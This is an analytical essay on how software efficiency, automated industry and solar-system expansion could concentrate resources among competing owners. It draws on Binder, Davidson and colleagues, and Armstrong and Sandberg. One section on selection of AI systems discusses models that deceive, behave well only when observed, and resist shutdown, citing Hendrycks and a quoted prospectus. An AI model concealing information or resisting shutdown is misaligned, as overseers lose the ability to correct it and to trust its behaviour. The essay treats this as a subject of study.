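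One research note estimates that better software could raise effective compute by about 13 orders of magnitude, or 43 doublings, and better chip technology by about 6, or 20 doublings. Building more chips would add further doublings until energy runs short. The note describes itself as rough and expresses limited confidence in its methods and conclusions.

Davidson and colleagues begin their software estimate by comparing AI training with human learning. They estimate that a human brain performs 10^24 FLOP over a lifetime of learning, where a FLOP is one arithmetic operation. They assume that GPT-6 will need 10^29 FLOP of training, because they suppose it will be as far ahead of GPT-4 as GPT-4 was of GPT-2. If each operation is as useful in the model as in the brain, the model learns 100,000 times (5 orders of magnitude) less efficiently than a person.

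Software could then surpass the brain. People spend only a small part of their time on focused study, and much of what they learn from is of poor quality. Brains also have to meet biological constraints, and people have to coordinate through language. Evolution searches blindly, and people differ widely in ability, so better designs than the typical brain probably exist. Davidson and colleagues add another 4 to 12 orders of magnitude for these potential gains, based on then-unpublished work by Davidson. The total is 9 to 17 orders of magnitude, with a midpoint of 13.

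The range is 30 to 56 doublings. An owner who starts with a 10% share and has a lasting growth gap of 5% would end with 24% after 30 doublings and 44% after 56. The uncertainty in software alone is about 27 doublings, which is more than the total expected from chips.

The starting point is also uncertain. Epoch estimates that training Grok 4, a 2025 model from xAI, took 5 × 10^26 FLOP, but marks the estimate as speculative. If a model trained with that much computation learned as much as a person does, it would be only 500 times less efficient than the brain, and the midpoint would fall from 43 doublings to about 36. If learning that much took more than 10^29 FLOP, there would be more room for improvement than Davidson and colleagues suppose. Some gains will also come before AI has automated most work, so they fall outside the growth window.

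Davidson and colleagues measure chips by operations per joule, and today's chips perform about 10^13. An earlier estimate by Epoch leaves room for a 200-fold improvement within the current technology, or nearly 8 doublings. The ultimate ceiling comes from Landauer's limit, a law of physics that lets a computer erase at most about 3 × 10^20 bits per joule.

An operation that takes two 8-bit numbers and returns one erases at least 8 bits, and the estimate uses 10 to allow for intermediate steps. This gives a limit of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, which is about three million times today's level, or 6.5 orders of magnitude, rounded down to 6. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing bits, could in principle exceed this limit. The calculation shows what physics permits, not whether anyone can build such chips.

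Software and chip technology together come to about 63 doublings. That would be just enough for an owner growing 5% faster than the rest to go from 10% to half of the total. But these doublings change shares only while some owners have better technology than others.

### When better software changes shares

If every owner runs the same software, any improvement multiplies everyone's effective compute by the same factor, so each owner's share depends on how much of the hardware they own. An owner with 10% of the chips has 10% of the effective compute both before and after the 43 doublings.

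Usually, rivals match an advance after a delay. If software efficiency doubles every T months and everyone else is L months behind, the leader's software is better by a factor of

2^(L/T).

The table shows what this would mean for a leader who owns 10% of all chips, if every other owner were four months behind.

| Time for software efficiency to double | Leader's software advantage | Leader's share of effective compute |
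|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.26 times | 12% |
| 4 months | 2 times | 18% |
| 1 month | 16 times | 64% |

*A leader with 10% of all chips and a lead of four months.*

The leader's share stays the same however many doublings pass, because a fixed delay in copying does not compound. The share rises only if progress speeds up while copying doesn't. But AI systems that help invent new methods would presumably also help rivals work them out, so the delay might shrink as progress accelerates.

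Gaps in software quality compound if owners keep their methods secret and each has to make its own discoveries. Suppose one owner's software improves 10% faster than everyone else's. When it reaches the limit after 43 doublings, the others have gone through 39, so the leader's software is 15 times better. If the leader owns 10% of the chips, it then has 62% of the effective compute. Its share falls back to 10% once the others reach the same limit.

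A software lead is temporary, whereas an owner can take land or energy before others get to it. How far shares move therefore depends on what the leading developer acquires while it is ahead, not just on the number of software doublings. The developer could earn more and buy chips with the proceeds, or turn its lead into lasting control over its rivals.

A lead could also grow through a feedback loop that Davidson and colleagues describe, in which AI develops better AI software. An owner with more effective compute could make discoveries faster and pull further ahead. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan to achieve this, which the company calls "closing the loop", and a claim that it will lose to its rivals if it fails. If the loop were strong enough, one owner could end up far ahead of another with identical traits because it started a few months earlier, so selection would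 have little effect on the outcome.

So far, rivals have caught up within months. Epoch AI found that since January 2026, the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, have been four months behind the best closed models on average. The gap averaged 8 points on its Capabilities Index, similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023. That delay was never shorter than four months and once reached 14.

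One follower shows how much efficiency can change in that time. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a Chinese open-weight model from April 2026, scored about the same as GPT-5 had eight and a half months earlier. Epoch estimates that training it took about a seventh as much computation, though the estimate for GPT-5 is speculative.

A follower can catch up by reading published research, hiring a rival's staff, training its model on another model's answers or discovering the same thing independently, and these delays don't show which happened. For the distribution of effective compute, the route matters less than the delay. A more serious problem is that the index mostly covers released models. If a developer kept its best system for its own use, rivals could be further behind than the scores suggest.

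If a lead of a few months is typical, the advantage passes to those who own the hardware. Once good software is available to everyone, a company that owns data centres can run it without paying a developer for a better version. Anthropic rents much of its hardware. Mowshowitz puts its commitments to pay for computing at about $800 billion, and its suppliers include Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Similarly, a more efficient chip does not change shares if its maker sells it to everyone on the same terms, but does if the maker reserves it for itself or a few buyers.

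### Selection of the AI systems themselves

The argument so far treats owners as the competitors and AI systems as their tools. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs Over Humans* that selection acts on the systems themselves. In *The Selfish Machine* (2025), the philosopher Maarten Boudry describes this argument and a reply he published with Simon Friederich.

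Hendrycks starts from three conditions for natural selection identified by the biologist Richard Lewontin: individuals vary, they pass on their traits, and those traits affect how well they survive and reproduce. AI systems seem to meet all three. Models from different companies differ, each generation builds on the one before, and the most successful stay on the market. Hendrycks expects competition to push people to leave more and more decisions to AI. Companies and governments would adopt whichever systems best helped them beat their rivals, and he thinks those systems would tend to be deceptive and power-seeking, with weak moral constraints.

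Boudry and Friederich accept that AI systems meet the three conditions, but point out that dogs bred by humans do too. Breeders mostly made dogs friendlier, because they didn't let aggressive ones reproduce. They argue that only blind selection tends to produce selfishness. AI systems, in their view, are still domesticated, because people decide which models to develop and release. The 17 changes of lead fit this description, since engineers designed each model and a company chose to sell it.

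Hendrycks's worry about ruthless competition remains, but Boudry answers that ruthless companies can still make safe products. Airlines compete hard, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety. Hostile states may want killer robots, but none would want robots that turn on their makers. Boudry concedes that superintelligent systems left to compete without human control could become very dangerous.

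The comparison with breeding has a weakness. A breeder can act only on visible traits, as Darwin says in the passage Boudry quotes. If companies keep the models that appear obedient, they may also keep some that behave well only when observed. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its models could "conceal or manipulate information" and try to resist being shut down. The argument about owners assumes that models are obedient, and today's systems do not fully meet that assumption.

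If the assumption holds, a system has no aims of its own for selection to favour, and it doesn't gain from being copied. Its owner replaces it when a better one is available, and the new system serves the same owner. Resources don't shift from people to AI, however many rounds of selection the models go through.

Owners can still instruct AI systems to show the traits that worry Hendrycks. An obedient system will deceive a rival if its owner tells it to, and if deception is profitable, deceptive owners will grow faster. Handing decisions to AI may also be profitable, because an owner who approves every step will act more slowly than one who doesn't. Rivals would soon copy this delegation, but some would refuse to deceive, so deception is more likely to produce a lasting difference in growth.

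Ruthlessness isn't always an advantage, though. The bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie in 1988 exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and Boudry notes that the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Passengers could choose another airline and victims' families could sue. A state that told its AI systems to cut corners would face less pressure of this kind, because its citizens can't easily leave and foreign victims may have no court where they can sue.

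## Automated industry on Earth

Rivals can copy good software within months, but someone has to build the factories, power plants and computers that put it to use. Physical production grows slowly today because every new factory needs human workers, who can't be manufactured. If AI systems could control robots well enough to do all physical work, industry could build everything it needs, including the robots that do the work. Its growth would then depend on how quickly the existing machines could make another set.

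A single workshop shows why this sets a maximum growth rate. Suppose its equipment is worth $1 million and, after paying for materials and repairs, it makes $600,000 worth of new equipment a year. If all the new equipment immediately starts producing more, the workshop doubles in about 14 months. Selling some of the equipment to pay for other things would slow it down, and only better methods or outside money could speed it up.

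### The maximum growth rate

Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, applies this reasoning to a whole economy in his 2026 series of posts *The AI Industrial Explosion*. No industry can reproduce itself alone, since steelworks need machinery and machine makers need steel. Binder therefore uses input-output tables, in which the US government records what each industry buys from every other. The 2017 tables cover about 400 industries, and companion tables list the buildings and equipment each industry holds.

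Let x be the list of every industry's yearly output. The matrix A gives the inputs that each industry uses up per dollar of output, D gives the cost of replacing worn-out capital, and K gives the stock of buildings and equipment that a dollar of yearly output requires. If households consume nothing and every industry grows at the same rate g, then

x = Ax + Dx + gKx.

Whatever production and repairs don't use up goes into new capital. Only one mix of industries satisfies this equation with every output above zero, and its growth rate, g, is the fastest the economy can sustain. In that mix, construction makes up about 20% of output instead of today's 5%, and machinery 17% instead of 1%.

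Replacing the workers with robots adds little to the cost. A robot that cost $30,000 and did $30 worth of work an hour around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks. The table shows how Binder's estimate changes as he adds more realistic assumptions, while still assuming no new technology beyond automation.

| Assumption added at each step | Plants run day and night, with pauses for maintenance | Plants never stop |
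|---|---|---|
| Labour is free | 10 months | 6 months |
| Robots and computers cost money | 11 months | 7 months |
| Mining and energy need more equipment | 12 months | 7 months |
| Buildings and equipment take time to install | 14 months | 9 months |
| Households consume part of the output | 26 months | 15 months |

*Time for a fully automated US economy to double its output.*

Binder expects a robot economy to fall between the two columns. It would double in nine months to 1.2 years if owners reinvested everything, and in 1.2 to 2.2 years if households consumed some of the output. He takes the level of consumption from a standard economic model in which people weigh the present against the future. In the table, this consumption leaves a little over half of output for reinvestment.

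Today's production methods suit such an economy poorly because companies chose them to save on expensive human labour. An old steel mill with many workers and little machinery would reproduce itself faster than a modern one if robots did the work. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets each industry use the best method from any of five years between 1947 and 2017. He also removes offices and other things that only human staff need, and allows cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. With these changes, his central estimate is a doubling every four to eight months.

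The economy couldn't start at that pace, because it makes too many consumer goods and too little machinery. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift towards making machinery. In that model, if owners reinvest half of output and new capital takes half a year to install, energy production takes 4.3 years to double the first time and 2.3 years the second. Old buildings help little, since most of the surplus is in housing, shops and offices. An owner who starts with machine-tool factories would therefore gain relative to one who starts with office blocks. That gain would count as chance unless a lasting trait had led the owner to buy the factories.

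### How doubling times could shorten

In *The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), Davidson and Hadshar estimate that an automated robot workforce would at first double about once a year, and they expect growth to accelerate from there. If robots become twice as easy to make, the same number of robots can build twice as many new ones, so the growth rate doubles. Based on how costs fell in other industries, they think this would happen after every one to five doublings in the number of robots.

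Suppose the doubling time starts at one year and halves after every three doublings. Thirty doublings would then take just under six years. Davidson and Hadshar use biology to estimate a top speed, and conclude that robots might eventually double within days or weeks. Fruit flies, which have brains, can double their numbers in days, while rats need about six weeks. However, a part of the supply chain that improves more slowly could limit the rate for robots.

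A reader of the post on *The Industrial Explosion* objected that solar panels would set a tighter limit, because a factory must first collect enough energy to build the panels for its successor. If a panel took ten days to generate the energy used to make it, panels couldn't multiply faster than 10% a day, so their number would take at least a week to double. Today's panels take about a year to generate that energy.

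In the fourth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder estimates how short the payback time could get. His design uses panels of thin plastic film that workers or robots roll out across the ground. The panels last only one year, but durability has little value because a panel that lasted 25 years would spend almost all of its life as a tiny part of a much larger system. With iron-air batteries for the night and 1,000-kilometre power lines, the payback time is about ten days. Most of the energy goes into building the power lines rather than the panels.

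Building factories also takes energy, and transporting materials takes time. After Binder allows for both, each of his four designs has a shortest doubling time of between about ten days and a month. These limits apply only to energy production. He thinks robots or computer chips, which have longer supply chains, could plausibly hold growth back more. The design also depends on solar cells that nobody yet makes at scale and on a battery catalyst that has so far lasted only hundreds of hours.

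### How many doublings fit on Earth

Faster growth reaches the limit sooner, but after the same number of doublings. Binder's table of materials runs from today's energy use of 18 terawatts (trillion watts) to 6,000 terawatts, which is what his panels would deliver if they covered all land. That is a 333-fold increase, or a little over 8 doublings.

| Limit | Power | Doublings from today |
|---|---|---|
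| Known reserves of iodine and caesium run out | 0.1 petawatts | 2.5 |
| Non-solar heat reaches 1% of absorbed sunlight | 1.2 petawatts | 6.1 |
| Solar panels cover all land | 6 petawatts | 8.4 |
| Industry uses 5% of incoming sunlight | 10 petawatts | 9.1 |
| Energy capture rises 3,000-fold | 54 petawatts | 11.6 |
| Industry uses all incoming sunlight | 200 petawatts | 13.4 |

*Limits to the growth of energy use on Earth.*

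The mineral limits look less firm than the others. Seawater contains iodine, and solar cells could do without caesium. Copper is a tighter limit, because covering all land with solar cells would take about 5.3 billion tonnes, three and a half times the known resources. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical uses, though the equipment would be somewhat larger and heavier.

Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025) gives a higher figure for one industry, estimating that chip production could grow by about 5 orders of magnitude, or 17 doublings, using energy captured on Earth. Chip production could grow faster than the energy supply for a while by taking power from other uses. If chips used 3% of the world's energy at the start and all of it at the end, energy capture would have to rise 3,000-fold, or nearly 12 doublings. That is probably close to the limit on Earth,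 since Binder's panels would deliver only about 20 petawatts even if they covered the oceans too. Capturing sunlight in space would add many more doublings.

Waste heat sets a separate limit on energy that doesn't come from the Sun. Solar panels mostly redirect energy that would have warmed the ground, though a dark panel absorbs more than pale desert sand. Nuclear and fossil fuels add new heat, which the planet can get rid of only by warming up and radiating more into space.

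The Earth absorbs about 120 petawatts of sunlight. Adding 1% to this with heat from non-solar energy would come to 2.4 watts per square metre of the Earth's surface, around 60% of the warming effect of doubling the carbon dioxide in the air. If such a doubling warms the planet by 3 °C, the extra heat would warm it by nearly 2 °C. Non-solar energy use would reach this level after about six doublings. Two more doublings would quadruple the extra heat, so the economy would have to switch to solar power to keep increasing its energy use without overheating the planet.

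### Why robots double more often than the economy

A new industry goes through more doublings than the economy around it because it starts smaller. Davidson and Hadshar count fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots built so far. If robots became as energy-efficient as human bodies, 5% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth could run 100 trillion of them. Reaching that number would take 30 doublings of the robot population but only 9 doublings of the world's energy use.

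This gives selection less extra room than it seems to, because robots make up a negligible part of the world's resources during most of those doublings. An owner with a growth gap of 5% could more than double a 10% share of all robots, but the owner's share of total resources would hardly change.

Existing factories can also build the early robots, in which case the owners with the most money to spend get the most robots. In a simple model in the second part of Binder's series, investors put a fixed fraction of the old economy's output into a self-reproducing sector each year. Total output doubles after about five years if they invest 13%, and after about twelve if they invest 0.1%. All the machines multiply at the same rate, so each investor's share of the new sector depends on how much it invested and when. Late buyers also pay more because everyone is bidding for the same machine tools.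 Owners' starting shares in the old economy therefore carry over into the new one, unless some owners notice the opportunity earlier than others.

### Reinvestment

Once industry grows by building more of itself, an owner's growth rate is roughly the maximum rate multiplied by the fraction of output it reinvests. In the time it takes an owner who reinvests everything to double its holdings 10 times, one who reinvests half doubles them about 5 times. If they start equal, the first ends up with about 2^5 = 32 times as much as the second, or 97% of their combined holdings. If both reinvest everything but one is 5% more efficient, and so grows 5% faster, it has only 1.4 times as much after 10 doublings, or 59% of the total.

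Resource limits hardly change the result for the thrifty owner. If the two own everything and growth stops when panels cover all land, the thrifty one will have about 25 times as much as the other, or 96% of the total. Eight doublings are therefore enough for selection to transform the distribution of resources, provided that owners' reinvestment rates differ this much.

In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, Binder (2026) expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to keep up with one another. The share reinvested differs most between owners who care about their relative size and owners who don't. A democracy whose voters wanted to enjoy the new wealth might consume half of it, while a ruler worried about a rival might consume almost nothing.

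The strength of selection also depends on whether consumption rises with wealth. Suppose an owner consumes half of its output at the start and never consumes more than that amount. Once its output has doubled three times, it consumes only about 6% of what it produces. However long growth lasts, it ends up about half as large as an owner who consumed nothing, instead of 32 times smaller. Selection would therefore act strongly against owners whose wants grow with their means, but barely at all against owners who want only a comfortable life and reinvest the rest.

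### Efficiency, delays and head starts

Differences in production methods can be much larger than 5%. Binder repeated his calculation for other rich countries, using less detailed data, and found that with free labour Germany's industry would grow at 39% a year and France's at 68%. If both kept their methods, the ratio of French to German industry would rise by a factor of about 170 in the time German industry doubled 10 times. That is hard to imagine in practice, since Germany could adopt French methods, and part of the difference may come from how the two countries measure their capital.

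Delays in construction weaken the effect of efficiency. In a one-industry example from the third part of the series, the growth rate g satisfies

g = k × e^(−gL),

where k is the yearly output per unit of capital and L is the delay before new capital starts working. If industry grows at 100% a year and the delay is one year, an owner with 5% more output per machine grows only about 2.5% faster. After 10 doublings, it is ahead by a factor of 1.2.

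The delay can differ a lot between owners, partly because of planning rules. In Binder's figures, industry grows about 34% faster if buildings come into use after an average of half a year rather than two years. If two owners start with equal industrial capacity, the faster one will have about 10 times as much by the time the slower one's has doubled 10 times. Rivals could copy the faster construction techniques, but a state that values careful permits or the views of local residents might refuse to loosen its rules, so this gap could last.

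A head start can matter more than any of these traits. Binder notes that if industry doubles every year, a two-year lead means four times the production. The ratio stays at four if both owners then grow at the same rate. Growing at a 5% faster rate would take 40 doublings to produce the same ratio.

The leader could pull further ahead if experience makes robots cheaper and owners keep what they learn to themselves. Suppose, as in the middle of Davidson and Hadshar's range, that an owner's growth rate doubles each time its stock of robots grows eightfold. An owner who starts with twice as many robots as an otherwise identical rival initially grows 26% faster. By the time its stock has grown 300-fold, it has about 20 times as many robots as its rival. This lead comes entirely from the larger starting stock, though it would look like the result of selection. If knowledge spreads freely, both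 owners benefit from all the experience and the ratio stays at two.

Land limits how much a state can gain by growing faster. Russia has about 11% of the world's land, and the United States and China each have between 6% and 7%. If every state filled its own territory with panels and did not expand beyond it, each state's final share of solar power would depend on its area and sunshine, and faster growth would only let it reach that share sooner. However, a state that filled its territory early could rent land abroad, build at sea or use its industrial lead to take territory by force.

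### From doublings to years

At the rates Binder calculates, eight to twelve doublings take roughly one or two decades. The slow first doubling adds two or three years.

| Pace of growth | 8 doublings | 12 doublings |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every nine months | 6 years | 9 years |
| Doubling every 1.2 years | 10 years | 14 years |
| Doubling every 2.2 years | 18 years | 26 years |
| Growth of 3% a year | 188 years | 281 years |

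*Time needed to reach the Earth's limits.*

The number of doublings is the same in every row, but slow growth leaves far more time for deaths, successions and wars. Most people who own large companies would live through a 15-year window. Over 250 years, their holdings would pass through about eight generations of heirs, any of whom could squander them. If an owner has a 1% chance of losing its position in any given year, the risk is 14% over 15 years and 92% over 250. Over the longer period, the replacement of owners would probably affect the outcome more than differences in growth rates, and many replacements would happen by chance.

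Fast growth also means more doublings before rivals copy a good idea, so its owner gains a larger lead. If one owner's method makes its industry grow 30% faster and rivals take five years to copy it, the owner gains a factor of 2.8 on them when industry doubles every year, but less than 5% when industry grows 3% a year. AI might shorten the delay, but rivals that have to rebuild their factories to use the new method would still need time.

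### The dispute over explosive growth

Most economists expect AI to add a few percentage points to growth at best. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) examines whether automation could instead make the world economy grow about ten times faster, and reviews nine counterarguments. These include regulation, production bottlenecks, the difficulty of making AI systems do what people want, and the pace of automation.

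The economists Jones and Tonetti argue that bottlenecks limit how quickly automation can speed up growth. They model production as a set of tasks that can't easily replace one another, so the slowest-improving tasks hold back the rest. As both the production of goods and the search for new ideas become more automated in their model, growth accelerates, but very slowly.

Weak links could limit the number of doublings as well as slow them. If people still had to do one task in 20, and nothing could replace that task, output could grow at most 20-fold, even if every worker moved to it. That is about 4 doublings, half as many as it would take to cover all land with panels. If people had to do one task in 100, the limit would be between 6 and 7 doublings.

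Binder uses the same example of one task in 20 to argue the opposite. He says that a 20-fold expansion would already be enormous, and that someone will probably have automated the remaining tasks by then. His input-output tables can't support that guess about technology. His stronger argument is that many of the tasks people might want to keep, such as singing or looking after children, aren't needed to make machines. Such services could become very expensive relative to goods and keep measured GDP growth low, while energy and machinery continued to double every year. Growth in energy and machinery matters more than measured GDP growth for owners' shares of physical resources.

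Binder briefly answers several other objections. His calculation assumes no research, so it doesn't depend on whether new ideas are getting harder to find. If companies took years to adopt the technology, that would only postpone the growth. If a government banned it, the work would move to a country that allowed it, and that country would soon be much richer. In an interview with Forethought, he also argued that competition makes restraint unstable. An agreement among all the major powers would weaken this argument, although Binder points out that they would also have to stop every other country from acquiring the robots.

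The calculation gives a maximum growth rate, and an economy can grow much more slowly than that. Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026) is a podcast interview with Binder. The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's work shows that such growth is possible but gives very little evidence of how likely it is. The US economy already grows far more slowly than its machines would allow, because people consume about four fifths of what it produces and there are no spare workers for extra factories. Automation would remove only the worker shortage.

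A reader of *AI Industrial Takeoff*, an early version of the series, asked who would buy the output if robots had taken people's jobs. The same discussion raised the possibility of rulers with limitless projects, such as ever larger statues of themselves. Binder estimates that giving everyone the living standard of a wealthy American would take more than ten times today's physical output, or between 3 and 4 doublings. Beyond that, growth would increasingly depend on owners who want resources for something other than ordinary comfort.

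Such owners could gain very quickly if the others were content to stop. Suppose everyone stopped expanding when the economy was ten times its present size, except for one owner with 10% of it. If that owner continued until panels covered all land, and the others let it use theirs, it would end up with 97% of the world's energy. This would take about 8 more doublings of its holdings, or about 18 years at the slowest of Binder's rates. The others could prevent this at any point by building again or refusing to give up their land.

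## Expansion to the Sun's full output

Nobody owns the space around the Sun, so an owner who has run out of land can keep growing there without taking anything from a rival. Davidson and colleagues estimate that collecting all of the Sun's output would raise energy capture about a billionfold, or 30 doublings, above what solar power on Earth could deliver. Combined with a 3,000-fold increase on Earth, that is a three-trillion-fold increase over today's level, or about 41 doublings.

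The Sun radiates 3.8 × 10^26 watts, about 21 trillion times the world's current energy use. Reaching that level would take 44 doublings, or just under 43 if collectors turn only a third of the light into useful energy. The estimate of 41 is a little low because three trillion times today's energy use is only 14% of the Sun's output. The difference has little effect on shares. For an owner with a 10% starting share and a growth gap of 5%, three more doublings raise the final share only from 32% to 34%.

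Based on its size and distance from the Sun, the Earth receives about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the figure as two-billionths, which is more than four times too high. Using that figure would reduce the count of doublings by two.

Forty-one doublings are also enough for a 5% growth gap to outweigh luck of the size assumed earlier, unlike the dozen available on Earth.

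### Taking Mercury apart

*Eternity in six hours* (Armstrong and Sandberg, 2013), a paper about sending probes to other galaxies, contains the best-known plan for collecting the Sun's energy. It proposes a Dyson swarm, a vast number of separate collectors orbiting the Sun. Self-copying machines on Mercury would mine rock and metal, and electromagnetic launchers would throw the material into space. Factories would turn it into large, light mirrors that focus sunlight onto generators. The swarm would beam energy back to Mercury to power more mining, which would supply material for more mirrors.

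The plan starts with one square kilometre of solar panels on Mercury. Armstrong and Sandberg assume that a third of the sunlight becomes usable energy, that a tenth of this energy lifts material off the planet, and that the rest goes into processing or is lost. Half of the material is good enough for collectors, and turning it into collectors and moving them into orbit takes five years.

Pulling Mercury apart against its own gravity takes 1.8 × 10^30 joules, which the Sun gives off in 79 minutes. Even with the losses in the plan, a finished swarm could supply that energy in about 40 hours, so nearly all of the time goes into growing the swarm from a small start. Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that Mercury would be fully dismantled after 31 years and 85 days, with most of the mass leaving in the last four years. The last collectors would be in place five years later, about 36 years after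 the start.

Their numbers imply a doubling time of about eight months, though they don't state one. The swarm grows from one square kilometre to 4.2 × 10^16, which is 55 doublings in 36 years. A square kilometre of collectors near Mercury receives 9 gigawatts of sunlight, of which 0.3 gigawatts go into lifting. At 9 megajoules per kilogram, it launches about 5 million tonnes in five years, enough for some 670 square kilometres of new collectors. The five-year processing time is therefore not the doubling time, although in a reply to a reader of the forum post *3 stages of competition for the long term future*, its author mistakes one for the other.

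The first 24 or so of the 55 doublings bring the swarm up to the energy that solar power could supply on Earth. The remaining 31 is close to the estimate of 30, and those doublings would take about 20 years at this pace. An owner with a large industry on Earth could skip many of the early doublings by sending more equipment at the start.

### The most speculative steps

Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details matter little as long as the feedback loop works, because exponential growth would then capture the Sun's full output within a few cycles. The loop is the most speculative part. The machines would have to make everything they need, including their own electronics, without supplies from Earth or human repairs. To justify this, Armstrong and Sandberg assume that people can eventually reproduce anything found in nature and automate any task. They cite a 1980 NASA design for a self-copying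 factory on the Moon, but nobody has built one.

The speed of the final stage is also doubtful. A reader of Rational Animations' *Let's take over the universe in three easy steps*, a video script based on the paper, calculated that dismantling Mercury in about a year would require removing a thousand tonnes an hour from every square metre. If the work were spread over the plan's last four years, the rate would still be about 125 tonnes an hour per square metre.

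Waste heat looks like a worse problem. In the plan, nine joules go into processing and losses for every joule that lifts material. If all of those nine joules became heat on Mercury during the last four years, the surface would have to reach about 13,000 °C to radiate it away, more than twice the temperature of the Sun's surface. Machines would have to do most of the processing elsewhere or work far more slowly. If heat limited the rate of mining, the swarm would stop doubling long before it captured all the sunlight, and further growth would depend on who controlled the mines.

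Using less material would avoid much of this. In *The far future of intelligent life*, Armstrong calls dismantling planets the conservative assumption, and calls it daring to assume super-materials that would make this unnecessary. The paper's numbers allow for iron mirrors half a millimetre thick, but a film a thousandth of a millimetre thick on a light frame would probably be enough. The film for the whole swarm would have about a thousandth of Mercury's mass, so asteroids might supply it. They are easier to mine and cool because they have weak gravity and a lot of surface for their mass.

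Estimates of the total time vary accordingly. *3 stages of competition* estimates that a swarm would take between 20 and 60 years, and calls this a subjective opinion. One reader pointed out that a million tonnes of equipment could grow to Mercury's mass in about four years if it doubled every month. The author replied that the supply of a rare material, such as one needed for computers, might limit the growth rate instead.

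### Head starts against growth gaps

Suppose two owners send equal amounts of equipment and expand equally fast, and neither can block or buy out the other. If one starts three doublings earlier, it always has 2^3 = 8 times as many collectors as the other, so it holds 8/9 of them when space runs out. At eight months per doubling, that is a lead of two years.

A growth gap produces the same result more gradually. If two owners start together but one grows 10% faster, the faster one has 2^(0.1 × 30) = 8 times as many collectors by the time the slower one has doubled 30 times. (If they were the only two owners, the faster one would fill the available space slightly before that, leaving a ratio of about 7 to 1.) A head start of h doublings is worth as much as a growth gap of d that lasts for h/d doublings, so an owner who starts three doublings late but grows 10% faster would catch up just as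 growth ends.

| Growth gap | Ratio after 12 doublings on Earth | Ratio after 30 doublings in space | Head start in space with the same effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.1 | 1.2 | 2.4 months |
| 5% | 1.5 | 2.8 | 1 year |
| 10% | 2.3 | 8 | 2 years |
| 30% | 12 | 512 | 6 years |

*Holdings of the faster owner relative to an equal-sized rival, with collectors doubling every eight months.*

Small lasting advantages matter more in space because they compound over more doublings. On Earth, an owner who consumes a tenth of its output would end up 2.5 times smaller than one who reinvests everything, but would still be a major power. Another 30 doublings in space would widen the gap by another factor of 10.

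First access matters more in space than on Earth because no area is reserved for latecomers. A state that industrialises late on Earth still has its own territory to fill with solar panels. In space, an early starter can keep expanding into the area a latecomer would have used, and once that area runs out, the ratio between their shares stays fixed. The early start may reflect a lasting willingness to invest decades ahead, or only luck.

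A latecomer can make up for lost time by sending more equipment. *3 stages of competition* models a rival who needs about 80 times the first owner's initial investment to catch up after a four-year delay, and 150 times after five years. If the first owner spent $500 million, the rival would have to spend $40 billion after four years, which a large state could easily afford. If the rival's industry on Earth doubled every year during the delay, it would be 16 times larger, so the required investment would have grown only fivefold relative to that industry. But if the first owner's equipment doubled every eight months, a ten-year delay would raise the price of catching up to about $16 trillion.

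One reader of the post doubted such delays would occur, because every country with the technology would be racing to grow and none would wait a year. The author replied that a weaker country might put its resources into space while stronger ones concentrated on growth or survival on Earth. The author puts the chance that anyone could disguise a swarm as an asteroid mine at only about 20%, and thinks the disguise would not last long. Another reader objected that developing the equipment would take a research programme larger than Apollo, which would be hard to hide.

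A head start in building collectors may also be less secure than it appears, because anyone who builds closer to the Sun can shade the collectors behind. Capturing all the sunlight at half of Mercury's distance takes a quarter of the area needed at Mercury's distance, which saves two doublings. Heat limits how close the collectors can go, so the advantage could pass to the owner with the most heat-resistant design, even if that owner started late.

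### How existing shares could carry over

Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) leaves open whether a country with 60% of world output would get 60% of the solar system's resources or more than 90%. Even a proportional division could make a temporary lead permanent, because a country that briefly held 90% of world output could claim 90% of space resources before others caught up with its technology.

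Open access to launches would help existing shares carry over, because all owners could start at the same time and send equipment in proportion to their wealth. Access is already uneven. An essay in The Space Review argues that large satellite networks crowd other missions out of launch slots, licensing and radio spectrum. Debris in orbit is a smaller worry, since Forethought's *Space Debris and Launch Denial* concludes that even a fairly severe chain of accidental collisions would barely raise the cost of leaving Earth. Even if all owners started together, differences in growth rate would still change their shares. An owner who began with a tenth of the collectors and grew 10% faster than the others would have 47% of them after 30 doublings.

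Tradable claims could also weaken the effect of differences in growth rates. If owners could buy rights to portions of the Sun's output before anyone could collect it, an owner with 10% of the world's wealth could buy about 10% of the rights. Whoever built collectors fastest would then have to pay the rights holders. Once collectors were cheap, most of the value would be in the sunlight, so most of the income would go to the holders. City Journal's *Data Centers in Space?* points out that satellite operators currently can't secure exclusive rights even to an orbital path around the Earth.

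An agreed division need not follow existing shares. The United States produces about a quarter of world output but has about 4% of the world's people, so it would lose most of its relative position if space were divided equally among everyone. A country that expected to win a race would probably refuse an equal division. Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025) raises the question of whether such a division should include future generations and digital people, and predicts that without an agreement, whoever seizes the resources first will probably keep them. A ban on seizing space resources would prevent the 30 further doublings for as long as it held, so shares would depend on what happened on Earth.

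80,000 Hours' *Space governance* suggests that agreement may be easiest on questions that are not yet urgent. While nobody knows who will lead, more countries have reason to prefer a guaranteed share. Clear rules could also help stop a country or company that tried to take everything, because others would be more likely to intervene while they still could.

### Legal claims to resources in space

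The 1967 Outer Space Treaty bars countries from appropriating outer space or any celestial body by claiming sovereignty, by use or occupation, or by any other means. It does not explicitly settle who owns material a company mines. *3 stages of competition* notes that many people think this ban forbids mining. The United States, Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed laws that let companies own what they extract without owning the ground it came from, and Russia has criticised this approach. Space agencies have already treated asteroid samples as their own property.

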